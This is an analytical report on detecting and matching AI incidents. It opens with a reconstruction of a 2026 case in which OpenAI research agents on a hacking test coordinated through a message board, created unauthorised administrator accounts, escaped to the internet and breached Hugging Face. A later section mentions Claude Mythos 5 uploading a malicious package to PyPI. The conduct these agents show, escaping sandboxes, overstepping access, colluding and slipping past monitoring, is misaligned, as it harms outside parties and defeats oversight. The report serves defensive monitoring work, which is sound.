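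The alert of 27 June is the most troubling, because the responders understood much of what was happening. They traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but in a test of hacking ability, a port sweep might have looked like an agent attempting its task. The evening before, however, agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. A list of new administrator accounts takes almost no space and contains little private information, and the responders could have seen from it that the agents were doing more than taking the test in an unusual way. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July.

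After that discovery, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a password that many runs had shared, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. Tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues date the first runs in their data to about 21:00 that day, and by 00:06 the next morning agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. The rebuild had wiped the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the earlier message board and internet access existed, and the rebuild could not undo that training.

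*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". This summarizes the outcome fairly but covers different kinds of failure. OpenAI's staff saw the signals in May and June but did not stop the activity. They acted on the outage but fixed only part of the problem. The report does not show that anybody saw the activity on 8 July, so better monitoring would have helped most in that case.

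All these lead times depend on which event counts as the first harm. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran their own code in a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. If that was the first harm, the internet access on 8 July gave only about 32 hours of warning. If unauthorised use of anybody's account counts, the harm began in May, when agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face tokens (digital keys to their accounts). OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity of 26 May was connected to the July intrusion, but an organisation that wanted to protect outsiders' accounts could still have treated it as a separate incident.

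### Reconciling the dates

The published accounts seem to disagree about when the attack began, mostly because they date different events. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion with the first successful connection to the internet on 8 July, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Wijk and colleagues cover 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They also put the start of the Hugging Face attack on 11 July.

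Hugging Face's replay begins earlier, at 02:28 on 9 July, while the agents were still working through an outside company's system, and contains 17,613 actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's written timeline, in which the actions end at 14:14 on 13 July and the agents spend "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". OpenAI puts the first disclosure of internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, almost 58 hours (2.4 days) before the last action, which agrees well with Hugging Face's figure. The full set of actions covers about four and a half days.

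Two small differences remain between the accounts. OpenAI records the first code execution in the Modal customer's system six hours after the first action in Hugging Face's log. The earlier actions may have been preparation or failed attempts. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, whereas OpenAI dates it to 17 July. Neither difference affects the lead times in the table.

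Hugging Face has not published the exact time it detected the intrusion. Its disclosure on Thursday 16 July gives only "earlier this week". The company found the attack by using a language model to sort security alerts and then linking related ones. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, so slow weekend alerting may have added to the delay, though the company doesn't say so.

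Agreement on dates does not confirm OpenAI's account of its own decisions. The METR investigation did not cover May or OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, is the only first-hand public source on what its staff saw on 26 May and why they let the run continue on 27 June.

### Signals that nobody connected

OpenAI's responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders of its incident response were unaware of it or of the significance of the communication between agents. They therefore treated the outage as a security compromise to repair. If they had known about the June finding and the forbidden internet access in May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would find another route.

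Matching details finally connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account in its records. OpenAI had apparently seen no link when Hugging Face published its disclosure four days earlier. It had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

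Records from each layer should therefore include at least the time in UTC, the run, the model version, the task, the credential and the destination, so that they can be matched. Credentials identify a run only if each run has its own, and many of OpenAI's research runs had shared one. Recording how often models have solved each task also helps. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Longer runs were also more likely to use the board. An organisation could use solve rates and run length to decide which transcripts to check first, and recording them would take almost no storage and have almost no effect on privacy.

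Even with a shared identifier, somebody would still have had to open the June case when the July alert arrived. A case library could have helped with this if the responders had entered the message board as a near miss and included its first observable signs. The evidence supports the conclusion that useful signals existed and OpenAI did not connect them, but it does not establish that a matching system would have prevented the intrusion.

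### The problem of hindsight

The table contains only signals that turned out to matter. OpenAI doesn't say how many port sweeps, service failures or forbidden connections its research systems produced in an ordinary month that had no serious consequences. Pausing every run involved would have disrupted little work if responders saw one such alert a month. If they saw fifty a day, the on-call decision is easier to understand, though it still turned out to be wrong.

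Even a signal that looks obvious now can be ambiguous. At 12:56 on 6 July, after the rebuild and more than four days before the breach, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether they came from agents looking for a new way out or from engineers checking that the repair worked.

In a partial count of message board use, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. That would be high precision for a signature, but the agents recruited one another, so the result is closer to one event than to 1,200 independent tests. The earlier message board operated for more than seven weeks without leading to a known intrusion on the same scale.

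OpenAI now believes it could detect a repeat. After searching its old logs, it expanded its monitoring of written reasoning, and it says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate after it knew what to look for, and it has not published how often the new system flags harmless runs. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning signal. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, staff would probably have stopped the run of 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

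## Matching a system to past incidents by its purpose and setting

An organisation with thousands of cases in its library cannot run a signature for each one on every system, so it first needs to find the cases that involve systems similar to the one it is checking.

### Why names are a poor guide

Searching by model or vendor name is easy, but it returns mostly irrelevant incidents and misses many relevant ones. If a law firm uses a popular chatbot to summarise contracts, a search for the chatbot's name might return 200 incidents, of which only five concern legal work. The search would also miss the incident the firm most needs to see, in which another vendor's model invented a clause in a contract summary.

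Kornilova and colleagues argue that intended use is the best basis for comparison. They give the example of a code-completion tool that produced unlicensed code. That incident is relevant to any company whose programmers receive live code suggestions, whichever model makes them.

Matching by name remains useful when the fault lies in the model itself. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and any product that used the updated model could have inherited the problem, whatever its purpose. A library should therefore keep names as a second index.

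### Comparing intended uses

Incident reports and company records are hard to compare as they stand. A news report describes what went wrong and often leaves out what the system was for. A company's inventory of its AI systems gives the purpose, but mixes it with notes on data handling, controls and review status. For a taxonomy in 2023, McGregor and a co-author had people work out the goal of each system, which was slow and involved guesswork. Trustible's method, which Kornilova and colleagues described in August 2026, gives that work to a language model:

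1. For each incident, the model writes a short statement of intended use, of the kind somebody could plausibly have written before the system went live.
2. For each of the company's own systems, it writes a similar statement from the inventory and leaves out the governance details.
3. An embedding model converts each statement into a list of numbers.
4. Software compares the company's statement with those of all the incidents and ranks the incidents by similarity.

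For example, a report that a hospital's transcription tool invented a sentence in a patient's notes might become "Transcribe conversations between doctors and patients for the medical record". This statement omits the error because nobody would have included it in a plan for the tool. A clinic considering a different vendor's dictation tool would have almost the same statement, so the incident would rank near the top of the clinic's list of matches.

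Companies often keep much of their documentation confidential, so the method works from whatever they are willing to put in the inventory. An entry that reads only "AI assistant for staff" will produce a vague statement and poor matches.

### Embeddings and hypothetical documents

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two arrows' lengths.

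Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has only two numbers. The clinic's statement is (0.6, 0.8), the transcription incident is (0.8, 0.6) and an essay-grading incident is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The clinic's similarity to the transcription incident is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to the essay-grading incident is 0.6. The transcription incident ranks first, but 0.96 is not a probability, and another embedding model would give different values.

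Rewriting a text before embedding it comes from research on search engines. A question and its answer can look quite different, so a question's embedding may not be close to those of the documents that answer it. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (2022), Gao, Ma and colleagues had a language model write a hypothetical document that answered the question, then searched for real documents similar to the hypothetical one. They could also average the embeddings of several such documents and the question. On a standard web search test, the method raised the score for the quality of the top ten results from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100, with no change to the embedding model. When a much smaller language model wrote the hypothetical documents, the score was only 48.9.

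The hypothetical document may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expect the embedding to lose most of them, and the search returns only real documents. Trustible's method has less protection against errors because a model also writes the incidents' statements. If the model misunderstands a report and describes a tool for scheduling patients as one for diagnosing them, that incident will be misplaced in every later search. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misrepresentation. A person should at least check the statements for the most serious incidents.

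Averaging also assumes that the question has one meaning. A general-purpose assistant may draft emails, check contracts and answer questions about benefits, and a single statement covering all three might not closely match any of the relevant incidents. A separate statement for each use would be better. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) proposes a different remedy for the weaknesses of hypothetical documents, using relevance feedback from a language model. A company's reviewers could give similar feedback by marking the first results as relevant or irrelevant.

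The original text of an incident report is better than a statement of intended use for some purposes, such as finding duplicates. The AI Incident Database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes a tool that takes any text and returns the most similar incidents. The database's editors use it to check whether a new submission is already in the database. Two reports of the same car crash should match on the details of the crash, which a statement of intended use would leave out.

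### Farsight

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier tool for people who create AI applications by writing prompts. Each time a user runs a prompt, Farsight compares its embedding with those of more than 3,000 reports from the AI Incident Database, without rewriting the prompt or the reports. An alert symbol shows how many reports are similar, and the user can open a list of them.

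This can match the topic of a prompt but miss its purpose. In an illustrative scenario from the paper, a teacher writes a prompt for giving feedback on students' essays. Most of the articles she sees share her topic, AI and schoolwork, but are about students using AI to cheat.

Farsight labels a report "remotely relevant" at a similarity of 0.69 and "moderately relevant" at 0.75. Wang and colleagues chose these thresholds by finding the closest report to each of 1,000 prompts. The closest report scored at least 0.69 for 80% of the prompts and at least 0.75 for 30%. Similar prompts will therefore have matches at about the same rates, however safe or dangerous the applications are. The thresholds control how often users see an alert, but have no tested connection with harm.

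In a study with 42 participants, those who used Farsight later thought of 2.4 more potential harms on their own than before, while those who used existing guides showed almost no change. The harms were no more likely or severe on average. Farsight also generates possible uses and harms with a language model, so the incident reports may have contributed little to the increase. Participants rated the incident list lower than the other features, and some said the incidents were not very relevant to their prompts.

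### How RiskLens scores a match

RiskLens compares categories as well as text. Tang and colleagues collected 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new software, and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to label each description with one value for each of eight features: technology type, model class, application domain, deployment setting, scale of operation, target user group, interaction modality (such as text or voice) and output type.

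The score for a product and an incident is

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b)

where each m is 1 if the two have the same value for that feature and 0 if they do not, and β is the feature's weight. The text similarity, s, is the cosine similarity of the two descriptions, and b is a constant. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose an online shop is planning a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. The library contains a case in which an airline's chatbot promised a refund that the airline did not offer. The case, the weights and the constant of −4 are invented.

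| Feature | Weight | Shop's chatbot | Airline's chatbot | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology type | 1.0 | Language model | Language model | 1.0 |
| Application domain | 1.0 | Retail | Travel | 0 |
| Deployment setting | 0.8 | Website | Website | 0.8 |
| Scale of operation | 0.8 | National | International | 0 |
| Output type | 0.7 | Generated text | Generated text | 0.7 |
| Target user group | 0.6 | Customers | Customers | 0.6 |
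| Model class | 0.5 | Transformer | Transformer | 0.5 |
| Interaction modality | 0.4 | Text | Text | 0.4 |
| Text similarity | 0.5 | – | Similarity of 0.6 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 4.3. Subtracting 4 leaves 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57.

Suppose another case is the same as the airline's, except that the chatbot belonged to a retailer and revealed customers' addresses. Its application domain matches the shop's, so if the text similarity is the same, the total rises to 1.3 and the score to 0.79. The leak ranks above the false refund promise, although the shop would probably learn more from the airline's mistake. This happens because none of the eight features describes what went wrong.

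The real weights come from GPT-4o's ratings. Tang and colleagues sampled 50,000 of about 3.4 million possible product–incident pairs and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance and whether the application domains matched. They averaged the ratings, rescaled them to 0–1, and fitted the formula to 40,000 of the pairs, keeping 10,000 to check it. A score of 0.57 therefore means that GPT-4o is predicted to give the pair an average rating of about 3.3 out of 5, not that the product has a 57% chance of failing in the same way.

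Technology type received the largest weight (1.178), followed by application domain (1.058). "Technology type" here means a broad class such as computer vision, not a vendor or model, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the advice to compare purposes instead of technologies. The weight for application domain is high partly because a matching domain was one of the criteria for the ratings. Adding categories to text similarity cut the average squared error in predicting the ratings by about two thirds.

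### What the RiskLens results measure

Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens against a baseline that ranks incidents only by how similar their text embeddings are to the product's. They gave GPT-4o one recommendation from each method, without naming the methods, and had it choose the more relevant one.

| Test | Design | RiskLens preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 50 products outside the training data; top five recommendations compared position by position | 212 of 246 (86.2%) |
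| Later products | 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026; top recommendation only | 128 of 150 (85.3%) |
| Model with 13 more features | Same baseline, but revised judging criteria | 224 of 245 (91.4%) |

The second result is encouraging because the advantage over the baseline hardly changed even though the mix of products had changed a lot. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the earlier products and 18% of the later ones.

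The rise from 86.2% to 91.4% does not show how much the 13 additional features helped. These features, which include failure mechanism, existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and legal jurisdiction, came from comments by participants in the user study. The researchers then told the judge to consider many of the same things, so a model with those features should do better under those criteria. Some of the features also require guesswork. For example, a language model has to predict the failure mechanism of a product that has not yet failed.

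A more basic limitation of all three tests is that GPT-4o chose the features' values, supplied the training ratings and judged the results. RiskLens, unlike the baseline, had therefore been trained to predict the judge's ratings. To check GPT-4o's judgments, one researcher assessed 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, a kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that GPT-4o's judgments were not arbitrary, but the check was small and the researchers who did it had built the system.

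More human judges might not settle the question, because people disagree about potential harms. In the Farsight study, three people from a group of seven with experience in responsible AI rated each harm, and their average agreement (kappa) was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

In a better test, researchers would rank incidents for a set of new products, follow the products for a year or two, and check whether the failures that occurred resembled RiskLens's top five recommendations more closely than the baseline's. The test would need many products. If 2% of the 755 later products had a publicly reported failure (an invented rate), there would be only about 15 failures to study. For now, the percentages support the claim that RiskLens finds incidents GPT-4o considers relevant, but not that it can predict harm.

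The user study has a similar limitation. The 21 participants, all familiar with AI, drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. One said their first judgement had been a "gut feeling" and the incident descriptions gave them a way to justify it. But the study had no control group and nobody independent rated the plans, so some of the improvement might have come simply from spending an hour thinking about the product.

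### Turning incident counts into risk scores

RiskLens ranks individual cases. CORTEX, a framework from Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, instead scores 29 kinds of failure, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. It gives each kind a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, according to how its number of entries in the AI Incident Database ranks against the others, and an impact (I) of up to 5. It then combines them as

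U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

where k controls how steeply the result rises. The published scores fit a k of about 0.12. Discriminatory outcomes have the maximum for both likelihood and impact, which gives a U of 0.95.

U makes up 35% of the final score. The rest comes from five modifiers for the system's social context, governance, technical exposure, environment and remaining risk after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot, these add 0.438 to the score of every kind of failure. Discriminatory outcomes score 0.770, and abuse of feedback loops still scores 0.438 despite a likelihood of zero. With the default values for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the modifiers would add 0.563 to every kind. This would raise the scores without changing their order, so a hospital can't use these modifiers to decide which failures to watch for first.

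That order depends heavily on the counts, which are a weak basis for estimating likelihood. They measure how often people reported a failure and aren't adjusted for how many systems were in use. Muhammad and colleagues say they sorted more than 1,200 incidents into the 29 kinds, but the counts in their table add up to 624. The mix of reports is also skewed. According to MIT's *Incident Overview*, which uses a language model to classify incidents, the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, and about half of all incidents were intentional. Neither fact helps much in estimating how likely a clinic's dictation tool is to make a mistake. CORTEX may help a company organise a list of risks, but a low score is a poor reason to leave a failure off the list.

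### Keeping the ranking current

A ranking can become outdated because new incidents occur or because the system changes. Kornilova and colleagues recommend matching continuously rather than in a single review. New incidents are easy to handle. The AIAAIC incidents that Tang and colleagues added between November 2024 and June 2026 averaged about 84 a month. At that rate, a company with 200 AI systems would need roughly 17,000 comparisons a month, which is little work for a computer. Staff need to read a new incident only if it enters the top five matches for at least one system.

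Changes in use are easier to miss because a company might not update its inventory. The company should repeat the matching whenever a system gets a new group of users, tool, country or model. It can also check the telemetry for unplanned changes. Suppose customers start asking the shop's refund chatbot whether two food supplements are safe to take together. The inventory would still describe a refund tool, but the relevant incidents would now include bad medical advice. Once a month, a language model could write a statement of actual use from a sample of conversations, and a reviewer could compare it with the official statement.

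The method of comparison needs maintenance too. If a company changes its embedding model, it must embed every statement again, because similarities between embeddings from different models are meaningless. Categories can also become outdated without a visible error. In RiskLens, GPT-4o assigned all 755 later products a value for every feature, but it had to choose from the existing options, so its answers do not show that those options fit the products.

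### Choosing which signatures to run

A ranking also helps an organisation decide which signatures to run on live data. Suppose its library has 300 signatures, and each flags 0.1% of harmless runs. If almost all of its 20,000 runs a month are harmless, each signature will produce about 20 false alarms a month. If the alarms did not overlap, running all 300 signatures would produce about 6,000, while running only the 30 from the best-matching cases would produce about 600. However, the organisation would then detect none of the failures covered only by the other 270.

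Before switching on a signature, someone should check that the conditions for the original failure exist in the new system and that the telemetry contains the necessary signals. For the shop's chatbot, the airline's case suggests a signature for promises of refunds that the shop's policy does not allow. That signature requires a record of the chatbot's answers and an up-to-date copy of the policy. The signature for leaked addresses can wait if the chatbot has no access to customer records. If the shop later gives it access, that signature should be switched on the same day.

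Purpose alone is a poor way to choose signatures for agents. OpenAI's model was trying to improve a machine learning benchmark result when it opened the public pull request, and Claude Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test when it uploaded its package to PyPI. Their statements of intended use would have little in common, but both agents could run code and keep trying for a long time, and both published something on an outside service that they should not have used. Tools and permissions should therefore count for at least as much as purpose when choosing signatures for agents. Signatures for the most severe failures should run on every agent that has the means to cause those failures, wherever the signatures rank.

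Trustible's method, RiskLens and Farsight all produce material for a person to read. None of them chooses signatures to run on live data, so their results are not evidence of how well such rankings would choose them. An organisation could test this by applying its full set of signatures to a random sample of runs and counting the real failures that the selected signatures would have missed. For rare failures, the sample would have to be large.

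## Matching metrics, logs and event sequences

Once an organisation has decided which past failures to watch for, it needs software to check live data for them. If one or two measurements identify a failure, a simple rule is enough. Other failures appear only as a combination of many measurements, or as ordinary events in an unusual order, so engineers have to compare whole patterns.

### Rules

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a rule from Microsoft's monitoring that raises an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls to other services failed in the past 60 minutes. In one incident, the software attached 82 failure messages to the alert. Most recorded only that a call had failed or timed out, but six recorded the cause, which was that the secret keys an application uses to prove its identity had expired.

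Such a rule can be slow or wrong. Suppose a service makes 2,000 calls an hour at a steady rate. If its failure rate jumps from zero to 10%, the hourly average takes 24 minutes to reach 4%. If every call fails for two minutes and the service then recovers, about 67 calls have failed, or 3.3% of the hour's total, and nobody receives an alert. At night, when the service makes only 20 calls an hour, a single failure is 5% and triggers an alert. A lower threshold or a shorter period would catch the first two problems sooner, but Chen and colleagues note that it could also produce more false alarms.

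To catch this particular failure again, an engineer could write a narrower rule that raises an alert whenever a call fails because a key has expired. Checking the expiry dates every day would be better, because the engineer could then replace a key a week before any call failed.

Both rules break easily. If a supplier rewords its error message, the first rule stops matching and nobody notices. The second misses a key that an administrator has cancelled early or that nobody put on the list. To detect the first problem, a team can send an artificial error message, in the supplier's current wording, through the monitoring system every week and check that the alert arrives.

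Rules for agents have the same weakness. A rule that flags new administrator accounts could have exposed OpenAI's agents in June 2026, but it would miss an agent that took over an existing account.

### Fingerprints of a system's state

Many failures produce no such telltale message. In late 2004, customers of a business application at Hewlett-Packard began waiting several minutes for transactions that normally took seconds. The logs recorded "stuck threads", which can have many causes. After several weeks, a team traced the problem to a shortage of database connections and fixed it by raising the connection limit by 25%.

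In *Capturing, Indexing, Clustering, and Retrieving System History*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2005) used this episode to test whether software could recognise a recurring problem from its effects on many metrics at once. They divided time into five-minute windows and labelled a window as slow if the average transaction took more than four seconds. They fitted statistical models to how each metric behaved in slow and in acceptable windows. For each window, they gave a metric 1 if its value was more typical of slow windows, −1 if it was more typical of acceptable ones, and 0 if the metric was irrelevant according to the models. They called the resulting list of numbers a signature, which later researchers called a fingerprint.

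When the software searched for fingerprints like those of the connection problem, 92 of the 100 closest matches came from windows with the same problem, a precision of 92%. There were 269 such windows, so recall was 34%. Raw metric values gave worse results, even after the researchers rescaled them to a common range.

The 92% figure probably overstates how well the method works. Each episode lasted for many windows, so some of the matches are likely to be between neighbouring windows of the same episode. Two mistakes by the operators are stronger evidence for the method. They treated one problem as new when it was a recurrence, which the fingerprints would have shown immediately. They classified another incident as a repeat although its fingerprint was very different, and a second manual diagnosis confirmed that it was a different problem.

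Five years later, Goldszmidt, Fox and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting the datacenter*, developed the idea for data centres with hundreds of machines. Operators can easily see that such a system has slowed down. It is harder for them to tell which kind of crisis they are facing, and so which repair to try. The method works as follows:

1. In each interval, summarise every metric across all the machines, for example by its median.
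2. Mark the summary as low (−1), normal (0) or high (1) compared with its usual range.
3. Average each metric's marks over the crisis to get the fingerprint.
4. Measure the distance from this fingerprint to that of each stored crisis.
5. Report the closest stored crisis, or "unknown" if even that one is further away than a chosen threshold.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents. The assistant starts to perform badly, and the monitoring system takes four readings, five minutes apart. The figures are invented.

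| Metric | Usual range | Readings | Marks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response time (seconds) | 1–3 | 2.5, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Failed requests | 0–2% | 1%, 1.5%, 3%, 5% | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Processor use | 40–80% | 35%, 30%, 25%, 25% | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Length of answers (words) | 150–400 | 90, 80, 80, 70 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

The company has stored three past crises. When the key to the document database expired, the fingerprint was (0.5, 1, −1, −1). A surge in traffic gave (1, 1, 1, 0), and a faulty model update gave (1, 0, 1, 1). The distance between two fingerprints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The current fingerprint is √(0.25² + 0.5²), or about 0.56, from the expired key's, 2.3 from the traffic surge's and 2.9 from the faulty update's. If the threshold is 0.9, the software reports the expired key, since only that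 crisis is within it.

It could have done so slightly earlier, after three readings, when the distance to the expired key was 0.69. After two readings the distance was 1.0, so the software would still have reported "unknown". If answer length alone had risen, the fingerprint would have been (0, 0, 0, 1). The closest stored crisis would have been the faulty update, at a distance of 1.41, so the software would have reported "unknown".

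Goldszmidt and colleagues tested their method on four months of troubleshooting data from a working data centre. The method gave operators the right information to begin a repair 80% of the time, in 10 minutes on average, 50 minutes before the operators' deadline. This is a stronger test than most in the field because the crises were real. But four months at one site can't include many crises, so the accuracy elsewhere could be quite different.

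The marks also leave out how bad a problem is, since failure rates of 3% and 60% both count as high. The method starts only after somebody has detected a crisis, so it shortens repairs more than it provides early warning. Ten minutes is fast enough when a service is slow, but not when an agent is about to publish stolen data.

### Failures that look normal in the metrics

Fingerprints are harder to use for generative AI because some of its failures do not affect the usual metrics. Chen and colleagues classified serious incidents in Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 by their main symptom. Poor performance accounted for 49.8% and failed deployments for 35.7%, and both are likely to show up in ordinary metrics. In the other 14.5%, the service returned an answer without reporting an error, but the answer was poor or harmful, or a content filter had failed. All four metrics in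 the table above could be normal during such an incident. A company would need to add measurements of content, such as the share of answers users reject.

In this study, people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, the figure cited earlier, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. The generative AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. Almost half of the generative AI services were also still in development or preview, so the difference may have narrowed since.

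The study reports a "false alarm rate" of 11.0% for monitors of generative AI services and 3.8% for monitors of other services. These rates are shares of the reported incidents, not of all harmless periods, so they correspond to precisions of about 89% and 96%.

The records also show that one symptom can have several causes. For example, gibberish in an answer may come from a faulty processor, a wrong setting or a bug. A matching fingerprint is therefore a reason to open the old case and check its cause, but applying the old repair automatically would be risky. Staff resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, which suggests that each stored fingerprint should link to one. However, the guides may not explain all of the difference, because familiar problems may be both easier to fix and more likely to have a guide.

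### Matching events in order

A fingerprint also doesn't record the order in which metrics changed, because averaging the marks gives the same result whichever changed first. Order often matters for agents. For example, opening an account after the sandbox has blocked a connection is more suspicious than opening one before.

Two runs may go through the same sequence at different speeds. Suppose the number of blocked connections in each ten-minute period of a past failure was 0, 2, 5, 1, and a live run produces 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 1. Comparing the first four readings one by one gives differences of 0, 2, 3 and 1, a total of 6, although the second run is only a slower version of the first. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one reading match several consecutive readings in the other series. The software finds the cheapest match with the formula

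D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

where a and b are the two series, and D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of a with the first j readings of b. Here the first 0 matches both zeros, the 2 matches both twos, and the total cost is zero. Engineers usually limit the stretching. Without a limit, five retries in a minute could match five retries in a week, which may mean something quite different.

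Software can align named events in a similar way if it allows gaps. A past failure might consist of a blocked connection, a search for another route, a new account and an upload. A live run may include dozens of file edits and tests between these events. If the first three events have occurred in the same order, the software can raise an alarm before the upload.

Many methods for comparing live numbers with past ones first rescale each series by its own average and spread, so that they compare its shape, not its level. But the average of a pattern can't be known until the pattern has finished. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, tested six methods designed to recognise a pattern from its opening, using recordings of hand movements in which an actor either drew a gun or pointed a finger. The methods were 87–95% accurate on recordings that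 had already been rescaled this way. When Wu and colleagues shifted each recording slightly up or down, about as much as tilting the camera by two degrees would, accuracy fell to 59–71%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) defends this field but accepts that the criticism casts doubt on some published results. It points out that many other methods do not need the rescaling. The low, normal and high marks in a fingerprint also avoid the problem because they depend only on earlier data.

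### Learning precursors from flight records

Alignment requires someone to choose the events that matter. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017) describes how software can instead learn them from flights that ended in an adverse event. The adverse event was excessive speed at about 1,000 feet during the approach to landing. An airline's records from about 15 months contained some 500 such flights. For each flight, Janakiraman used about 100 readings of roughly 60 variables, starting 25 nautical miles from the runway.

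The records showed which flights had been too fast, but nobody had marked the moments when they began to go wrong. Multiple-instance learning can work with labels of this kind:

1. A neural network goes through the flight in order and, at each reading, estimates the probability of the event from everything up to that point.
2. The highest of these probabilities becomes the probability for the whole flight.
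3. Training pushes this figure towards 1 for flights that were too fast and towards 0 for the others.

The network therefore has to give a low probability to every reading in a normal flight, but a high probability to at least one reading in a flight with the event. As a result, it tends to give high probabilities to moments that are common in flights with the event and rare in normal ones. Janakiraman treats a moment as a precursor if its probability exceeds a chosen level.

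In one flight, the probability rose when the aircraft was 13 miles from the runway and its speed setting was too high. It fell at about eight miles, after a correction. It rose again below about 1,500 feet because the flaps, which slow the aircraft, were extended late. At 1,000 feet, the aircraft was still too fast. A safety analyst could use this to see what went wrong and which correction helped.

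But the training requires only a single high probability, which could occur when the aircraft is already too fast. The network would then classify every flight correctly but provide no warning. Anyone using the method should measure how long before the event the probability rises. A precursor in this sense is also only correlated with the event, so removing it may not prevent the event.

The method suits agents in one respect, because reviewers often know that a run ended badly but not when it started to go wrong. However, the shortage of failures is an obstacle. The organisation in an earlier example had five forbidden posts a month, so it would need more than eight years to collect 500. It could provoke failures in a test environment instead, but the early signs there might differ from those in live use.

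### Harmless runs with the same opening

Wu and colleagues also object more generally to raising an alarm before a pattern is complete, because harmful patterns often begin the same way as harmless ones. Software that recognises the spoken words "cat" and "dog" from their first sounds will also respond to "catalogue" and "dogmatic". They add that parts of the pattern may be common on their own, and that unrelated events may look the same in the data, as "flour" and "flower" sound the same. When they inserted the hand movements into long stretches of random data, one of the early-recognition methods produced thousands of false alarms for every real detection.

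Agents have the same problem. Before Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, it came across instructions for a package that did not exist. Coding agents run into missing packages all the time, and nearly always for harmless reasons. Suppose an organisation looks back at a month of runs and finds the following (the figures are invented):

| Events so far | Runs | Runs that end in an unauthorised upload | Precision of an alarm here | Typical time left |
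| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package not found | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 90 minutes |
| Then a visit to a registry's sign-up page | 40 | 4 | 10% | 60 minutes |
| Then an attempt to get an email address or phone number | 8 | 4 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| Then an upload | 5 | 4 | 80% | None |

An alarm at the first event would be almost useless, and one at the last would be too late. Achenchabe and colleagues argue that software can learn to wait when the start of a sequence is ambiguous, and that the right time to decide depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause. Wu and colleagues had anticipated this argument, and held that a system that waits until it is sure is no longer doing early classification.

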